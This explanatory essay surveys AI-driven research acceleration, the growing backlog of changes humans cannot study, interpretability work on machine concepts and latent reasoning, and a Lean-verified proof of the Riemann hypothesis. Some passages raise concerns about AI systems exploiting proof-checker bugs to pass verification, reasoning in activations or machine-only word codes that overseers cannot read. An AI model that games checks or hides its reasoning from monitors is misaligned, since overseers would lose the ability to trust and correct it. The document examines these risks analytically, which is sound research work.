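OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the computing power available for experiments had also grown, so AI use may not fully explain the increase. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

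Tests on fixed tasks are easier to interpret because the goal and the measure of success are set in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

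Anthropic also tested models' judgement at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64 per cent. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

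*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people more directly, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the data for training a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same agent under the same limits, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Leading models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

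The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' results, and the pace did not accelerate. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real gain from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

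Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts invented no components either: 20 per cent of their solutions followed known recipes, 72 per cent combined known components and 8 per cent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, so the result does not necessarily show a limit on machine research.

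In TasteVal, the model worked on problems that someone else had chosen, and it could see a score of its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The drop is not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts did not attempt the harder version without the scoring rule.

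In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went further and gave agents no score to improve. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. Claude Opus 4.8 received two questions, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each, it had six days, $3,000 of credit to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. These researchers rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

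The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they lacked judgement about what to do when those hypotheses ran into problems. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half their credit unspent. Automated reviewers repeatedly judged their drafts inadequate, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

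Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Anthropic has also since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5, which did very well in TasteVal. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when it worked on one of the same questions with different software, so the failures were not limited to one model.

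Models can therefore be better than experts at pursuing a defined goal and still be poor at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. How much this slows self-improvement depends on how often AI research requires that judgement. Anthropic argues that it seldom does, because progress mostly comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while new ideas as significant as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be essential. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

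### Diminishing returns

Even if AI research were fully automated, progress could either speed up or slow down. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Software and AI have followed the same pattern, and according to the studies that Cunningham and colleagues review, better algorithms alone would not sustain accelerating progress. AI has kept up its pace only while the number of researchers and their computing power grew very quickly.

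The same history gives a rough estimate of a/b. The growth rate c·L^a·S^(−b) can stay constant only if a times the growth rate of L equals b times the growth rate of S, so a/b equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled every year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. But they also cite estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for all stages of training combined. With the same growth in effort, a/b would be between about 0.4 and 2.1, so the historical record is compatible with either acceleration or slowdown.

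There is better evidence that L has not yet been rising in proportion to S. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently made AI research about 9 per cent more productive, so a doubling of efficiency makes it about 1.5 times as productive. If a/b is 1, sustaining an acceleration would require research to become twice as productive with each doubling, or about 15 per cent more productive per point. On these figures the loop is not yet strong enough to do that, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. The 9 per cent is a rough estimate based on engineers' reported gains, and the surveys behind such reports have the weaknesses already described.

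The 9 per cent estimate also leaves out any improvement in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added their own result to the model and found that the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. They describe these calculations as naive extrapolations.

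An acceleration could also run out after it begins. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further progress on it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and think such spurts are likely because AI will improve some parts of training sooner than others. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

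Diminishing returns are therefore a strong objection to an endless explosion but a weaker one to a spurt, because even a two-year spurt could leave people far behind.

### The backlog of understanding

The growth model describes how fast software improves but has no term for the time people need to study the improvements. Suppose a team can study 20 changes a month well enough to explain what each one does to the system. The system makes 20 changes a month at first, but that rate doubles every six months.

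| Months | Changes made | Changes studied | Backlog at the end | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 120 | 120 | 0 | – |
| 7–12 | 240 | 120 | 120 | 6 months |
| 13–18 | 480 | 120 | 480 | 2 years |
| 19–24 | 960 | 120 | 1,320 | 5½ years |

After two years, the team has studied 480 of the 1,800 changes. Even if the team could explain any one of them after a day or two of work, nobody understands the system, because nobody has had time to study the rest. Wiener worried that people would understand a machine only after it had acted, and a lack of time is enough to cause this.

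A backlog can build up without explosive improvement. In the table, the rate of change doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. Even if the system settled at 21 changes a month, the backlog would still grow, though it would take ten years to reach 120.

More staff or better tools have a limited effect. Doubling the team's capacity at the start of the second year would still leave a backlog of 1,080 changes at the end of that year. To prevent a backlog, the team's speed has to keep growing as fast as the rate of change does. The table also understates the work because it treats the changes as independent, whereas 120 unstudied changes form 7,140 pairs that might interact.

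Early signs of such a backlog have appeared. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code rose, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In the shadow evaluations, experts needed days to grade research that the agents had done in six days. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were inscrutable. One grader complained that "dense and heavily hedged" prose often obscured what the agent had done.

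AI can do some of the studying. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes, and the company calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This makes the code safer, but a person who knows only that a change passed review does not know what the change does. The reviewer would shorten the backlog of changes people have yet to understand only if it also explained them in a way people could absorb faster than they could study the changes themselves. To keep up, people would have to read those explanations as fast as the changes arrive.

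A company could instead refuse to adopt any change until someone had studied it. This would prevent a backlog of changes adopted without study, but by Amdahl's law, human study would limit the system to 20 changes a month, however many it could propose. The growth model's explosive case therefore depends on the unstated assumption that nobody waits for people to understand one improvement before making the next. A company that waits gives up most of the speed, which is one reason proposals to slow development and proposals to keep AI understandable tend to come from the same people.

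The most promising way out is for a team to skip the history of changes and study a copy of the latest version. Many changes are trivial, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's switch to viewing files by line number, and later changes replace earlier ones. The team would then have no queue, but its knowledge would be out of date by the time it finished, and the growth model shows by how much. Suppose it takes six months to understand a version. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a team that starts at the beginning finishes when the current system is twice as good as the copy it studied. A team that starts at month 12 finishes at month 18, when the current system is nearly 12 times as good as its copy. With b = 1.4, the current system is only 1.6 times as good as the copy when a team that starts at month 12 finishes, and the gap is smaller for later teams. Strong diminishing returns would therefore let human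 understanding catch up, provided that later versions did not also take longer to study.

That proviso matters because S measures how good the software is, not how unfamiliar it is to people. A version 12 times as efficient might do the same calculations as its predecessor with less waste, in which case someone who understood the old version would understand the new one in an afternoon. But the efficiency might instead come from a way of representing the problem that no person has thought of, and then the estimate of six months would be far too low.

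## Whether machines form concepts that humans have no words for

People will understand a new version of a system sooner if it uses concepts they already have. But researchers have to look for a network's concepts in the numbers that pass between its layers, and then decide what, if anything, to call them.

### Patterns as directions

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and produces words again only at the end. A list of d activations is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a network can represent a pattern as a direction in that space. In a toy network with three activations, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) might stand for "this text is about the sea", though no single activation has that meaning by itself. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding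 the results measures how strongly a text shows the pattern. Activations of (3, 4, 1) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5, while activations of (4, −3, 1) give 0.

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more patterns than that if they overlap slightly. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6 per cent. This overlap does little harm while few patterns are active at once, but it makes the network harder to read. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) points out, one neuron may be involved in many seemingly unrelated patterns, so its activity doesn't reveal which of them is present.

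The simplest search starts from a known concept. Researchers collect examples with and without it and look for the direction that best separates the two groups. This technique, called a linear probe, finds only concepts somebody has already thought of.

A sparse autoencoder searches without such a list. It is a second network that learns to copy the activations x of one layer by way of a much longer list f, most of whose entries must be zero. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form:

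f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here x̂ is the copy, and ReLU turns negative entries into zeros. Training sets the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. It rewards an accurate copy and penalises active entries, so typically fewer than 1 per cent of the entries are active for any one input. Researchers call each entry of f a feature, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction.

To name a feature, someone reads the texts that activate it and looks for what they share. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" presumably concerns mathematics, and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" concerns misspellings. Since an autoencoder usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, researchers now ask a language model to propose the names. Another model then tests each name, for example by using it to predict which other texts will activate the feature.

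### Features that resist naming

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that some features match concepts people recognise, but many others are hard to interpret or don't fit human categories. It is difficult to estimate from this what percentage of features represent concepts that humans have no words for, because a feature can lack a good name for other reasons.

The categories that Kim and colleagues use to sort features don't include one for a consistent pattern that people fail to recognise. They tested their system on 16,384 features with the help of three experts. In their scheme, a feature may be well explained, or the naming model may have missed shared spelling or grammar, or a shared topic or tone. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have split one concept arbitrarily between two features, or produced a feature that responds to unrelated texts. An expert who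 came across a pattern that people can't recognise would see only unrelated texts and would have to call it noise. A count of unexplained features would therefore include both unrecognised concepts and failures of the tools.

Many of the nameless features are probably artifacts of the tools. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start with features that do not. The stable features were about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect explanation score. The unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, which suggests that they are accidents of one training run rather than concepts people have yet to grasp.

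The opposite mistake is to name a pattern that isn't a recognisable concept. A language model may give a fluent name to words that merely occur together often, and a second model may approve the name. To rule out this failure, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes a library of more than 33,000 automatically named concepts, compares the automatic names with names that people chose independently.

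Humans also don't share one fixed set of concepts to compare with a machine's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that concepts vary between cultures and languages, so a feature with no name in English might have one in Korean.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that a language model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, and that researchers have mostly studied the part of a model's meaning that people can interpret. The second claim is plausible, since researchers can only recognise what they have some idea of. To establish the first, someone has to find a pattern in a model for which people have no adequate concept and show that it helps the model perform a task.

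### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

The best evidence of this kind comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have.

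AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search produces one preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because it increases something, such as the activity of the pieces, and that a direction v in the activations represents whatever increases. They looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfied

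v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and an inferior one. If the preferred line avoids something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum leaves most entries at zero, so the concept stays simple. Nobody had to tell the procedure what to look for. To find advanced ideas, the team used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

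The procedure produced many directions that were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. The team first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. This student trained on some of those positions and then attempted others. The team kept a concept only if training on its positions helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

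The other filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would have passed both filters. Novelty here means absence from a sample of recorded human games, so some players may have known these ideas but seldom used them.

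The students in the last stage were four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer early version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never received a name or description of any concept. The results don't identify individual players.

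| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the concepts involves giving up material for a lasting advantage. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster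 who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

Another player did not learn a concept about gaining space while behind in material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected a similar pawn advance because Black could try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be harder or need more examples. They also suggest why AlphaZero's ideas differ from human ones. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and protect the king, and these rules affect which ideas even strong players consider. AlphaZero never learned these rules. It also chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will play perfectly, and its training does not reward finishing a game quickly.

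The study is small. It also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned a more general lesson, to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players of this standard already look for such moves routinely.

Even so, the study supports the claim that a machine can have useful concepts that people lack. Elite players apparently began to learn some of them from four examples each, which suggests that such concepts need not stay out of human reach. The players knew most of the ingredients but were surprised by how AlphaZero combined them. People can evidently start to use a concept before anyone has a word for it, since the team still found these concepts hard to label without oversimplifying and described one only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board.

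But the study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the first filter discarded every concept that the machine student failed to learn. The human students were also among the world's best chess players. An inspector of a self-editing system would probably be further behind it than Kramnik was behind AlphaZero.

Players of the board game Go have also learned from a machine. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, astonished experts with its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies.

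In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion about a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent on a balanced test. They write that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

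When a probe fails to find a human concept in a chess network's last layers, that is evidence that the concept is missing there, but it doesn't establish that an unfamiliar concept has replaced it. The last layers have to choose a move, and once control of the centre has influenced the choice, the network no longer needs to represent it. Schut and colleagues considered a similar explanation in 2023 for the part of AlphaZero that estimates who is winning, which doesn't need to keep track of individual pieces because its output is a single number.

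### Coining new words

The grandmasters could learn from examples because they already knew how to study a position. In other fields, people may need new words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for machine concepts and words that convey human concepts to machines. They accept that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but argue that a single word is easier to combine with others. For example, it would be hard to talk about a houseboat if people had to describe a house each time.

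A new word could also keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

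Their technique adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. Every word in a model has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input. The team put the new word into requests and adjusted its embedding until the model became more likely to give one kind of answer than another. They froze all the other weights, so the model behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent.

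Two of their experiments used new words to teach human concepts to Google's Gemma model. When asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never produced an answer of the right length, but it often did when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. The second experiment used a new word for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a hidden number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses found the number only about 20 per cent of the time. Ten random guesses would succeed 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69). With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

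Only the third experiment tried to convey a machine's concept to humans. Gemma scored its own answers, and the team trained a word to mean whatever separated the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. When asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive prose, and when asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The average scores for the two kinds of request were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. This reveals something about Gemma's standards, but people already have words for effusiveness and refusal.

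In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. They asked Gemma what each word meant, then tested its explanations by using them in requests in place of the words. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to the target. Detailed descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's explanations, moved them 83 per cent of the way, and the best single synonym moved them 39 per cent. Much of what the model had learned could therefore be put into English, though people had chosen these concepts.

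Some of the synonyms were strange, such as "lack", which Gemma gave for a word that meant one-sentence answers. When the team asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, and they are a small but clear case of ordinary English words affecting machines in ways no English speaker would expect.

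### The case for convergence

The opposing view is that capable systems will arrive at similar concepts because they deal with the same world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed one version, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, whose collisions quickly scramble almost all information about their individual paths. Only the temperature, the pressure and a few other quantities matter a metre away. Any mind, human or machine, that needed to predict the air's behaviour would find these quantities useful.

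The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that people already have the concepts. People have always felt warmth, yet scientists didn't clearly distinguish heat from temperature until the eighteenth century. A machine might likewise discover a natural abstraction that has no word yet. People would have a good chance of learning it, because they could find examples of it in the world.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they represent data in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, because both approach the same statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence between models, and even with the human brain, "overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree about what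 the models are converging towards.

A common measure of similarity between models compares neighbours. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 items. For each item, researchers list the ten others whose activations are closest to its own in each model, then count how many appear on both lists. If the models were unrelated, the two lists would overlap by about 1 per cent (10/999) on average. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the similarities between all pairs of items, both near and distant.

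Larger models can score higher on such measures simply because they have more layers to compare. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models of 12 layers offer 144 pairs to choose from, and two of 48 layers offer 2,304, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They shuffled the items so that those in one model no longer corresponded to those in the other, and used the resulting scores to estimate how much similarity arises by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction similarity still clearly grew with model size on the neighbour measures, but the trend largely disappeared on the global measures. Larger models were more alike in which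 items they placed close together, but showed little such trend in the distances between items.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The philosophical paper *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar activations may partly reflect spurious correlations, and argues that researchers should ask what a representation does in the system.

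For concepts, agreement about neighbours probably matters most. Two models that both place spaniels near terriers can both have a concept of dogs, even if they disagree about how far dogs are from cars. The finding that survived the correction therefore supports convergence.

This evidence is limited because the models in such comparisons learned from pictures that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write, so part of what they share may be a human point of view. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human games. It still developed many human concepts, and then developed some that grandmasters found unnatural.

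Even if capable models all approached the same accurate picture of the world, they might agree with one another on concepts that humans had never formed. The word "lack" hints at this, because it shortened two models' answers but would only puzzle a person. However, both models come from Google and may have learned it from similar training data. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject the idea that larger models will close the gap automatically. They argue that models came to seem more human as they approached human ability, but that a model that surpasses people must know things people don't. That seems right about knowledge but is less clear about concepts, because a model could know more by applying familiar concepts better.

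### Reasoning outside words

Language models are also tied to human concepts because they write out much of their reasoning. They do this partly because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next fragment of text. Writing down an intermediate result lets the network feed that result back into its first layer and continue.

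Latent reasoning lets a model reason without writing out its steps. In one design, the network's final activations become its next input without being converted into a word. Activations can carry far more information than text. A fragment of text chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most log₂100,000, or about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many, though in practice much of that is redundant. The activations can also keep several possible answers open, whereas choosing a word would commit the model to one.

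Training could favour latent reasoning because a reward for the correct answer is the same whether or not anyone can read how the model reached it. If latent steps produce more correct answers for the same computing power, training will strengthen them. Other pressures favour written reasoning. Human writing provides a vast supply of worked reasoning to imitate, but there is no similar supply of good activations. Engineers can also train a model on every word of a text at once, while each latent step has to wait for the one before. Even so, recent models can do more without written reasoning than their predecessors could.

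When a model reasons in writing, it has to put each intermediate result into human vocabulary. Latent reasoning, which doesn't use words, removes that requirement, so a model could carry a pattern that no sentence expresses well from one step to the next intact. But reasoning without words can still use familiar concepts, just as a person who adds two numbers silently uses ordinary arithmetic.

Researchers are trying to translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The descriptions read as plausible accounts of what the model that produced the activations is doing, even though the training rewards only accurate reconstruction.

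*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a successful reconstruction proves only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. The paper recalls a chess-playing machine built to impress the empress Maria Theresa. Its inventor opened it up to convince the audience that they could see how it won, but a human player was hidden inside.

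The objection is strong because words can serve as a code. A hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can distinguish 10⁴⁰⁰ cases, so two models could in theory rebuild activations perfectly from words that had lost their ordinary meanings. This already happens in a milder form with machine-only synonyms. In a better test, people would use the description to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

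### Whether self-editing would widen the gap

A self-editing system could loosen each of its ties to human concepts by training its successors on data that earlier versions produced, rewarding only results, and passing activations between copies without translating them. Its concepts might then drift towards whatever helped with its tasks, as AlphaZero's did. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that this drift would have limits, since the world would still determine which patterns were useful. Great ability also doesn't require new concepts. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* discussed a proof about prime numbers in which Claude used only known ideas.

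The self-editing programs built so far provide almost no evidence either way. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives kept their models' weights frozen, so the models' concepts could not change. AlphaZero did change its own weights through play, but Schut and colleagues searched it specifically for advanced and unfamiliar ideas, so their results don't show whether its concepts became less human overall as it improved.

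To detect drift, researchers would have to apply the same test to successive versions of a system. They could switch off one feature at a time and select those whose loss reduced the system's performance most. People would study examples of each selected feature and then judge whether it would be active in each of 40 new cases. Someone guessing would get 28 or more right less than 1 per cent of the time. If the share of selected features that people could learn fell from version to version, the system's concepts would be moving away from human ones.

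The result would mean little without a comparison to a series of equally capable models that people had trained in the ordinary way, because more capable systems might use less familiar concepts regardless of how they were built. The researchers should also count only features that reappear when they retrain the autoencoder, or they might mistake artifacts of the autoencoder for alien concepts.

Another experiment could measure how much a system depends on meanings that ordinary words don't carry. Researchers would make the system reason in text, have someone paraphrase every step, and let the system continue from the paraphrase. If this hurt performance more with each new version of the system, the system would be relying more on something the paraphrase had lost. People would have to do at least some of the paraphrasing, because another model might preserve a meaning that only machines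 understand, as Gemini did with "lack".

If people failed to learn a feature in such tests, that would not prove cognitive closure, since they might succeed with a better teacher or another year. The time they need also matters. If experts could learn an important feature in an hour in one version of the system but needed a month in the next, the concepts would still be learnable, but the backlog of concepts people had yet to understand would grow even if the system's rate of improvement had stopped rising.

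## Proofs and designs that work but that nobody understands

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero could trust its moves before they understood them because it won its games. Mathematicians can apply a stricter test with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, whether or not anyone can follow the whole argument. In November 2026, mathematicians relied on such programs to accept a proof of their most famous open problem before anyone understood it.

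### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Primes seem to follow no pattern, but a formula estimates how many there are up to any given size. Up to 10^12 it gives 37,607,950,281, which is 38,263 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such errors to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

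The function is also a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½. If he was right, the error in the estimate grows little faster than the square root of x, and it cannot exceed about 1.1 million when x is 10^12. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis.

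Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after working on it with Claude for months. By contrast, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, most of OpenAI's mathematical results of October came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler, related problem, and found the setting in which to try it. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas where Alpöge says he has little mastery.

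Alpöge published no paper. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. He thought it wrong to post something so unreadable, so he released only the version for the proof assistant Lean, which had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. When the proof appeared, even he had not mastered all the mathematics in it.

### A day of checking

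In Lean, each step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. A small core program called the kernel checks them all. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any proof that an AI writes in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

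1. *Is the formal statement correct?* It is Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel and several checkers in different programming languages accepted it.

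*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes to check the proof and another took just over three. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Several checkers are better than one because a single program might have a fault that lets a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that this worry grew during the year because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. People wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he built con-leche, the three-minute checker, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided ordinary set theory is consistent.

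### The lines people still have to read

These programs can verify that the code proves its stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, so someone has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a person must read, or roughly one line in 870,000.

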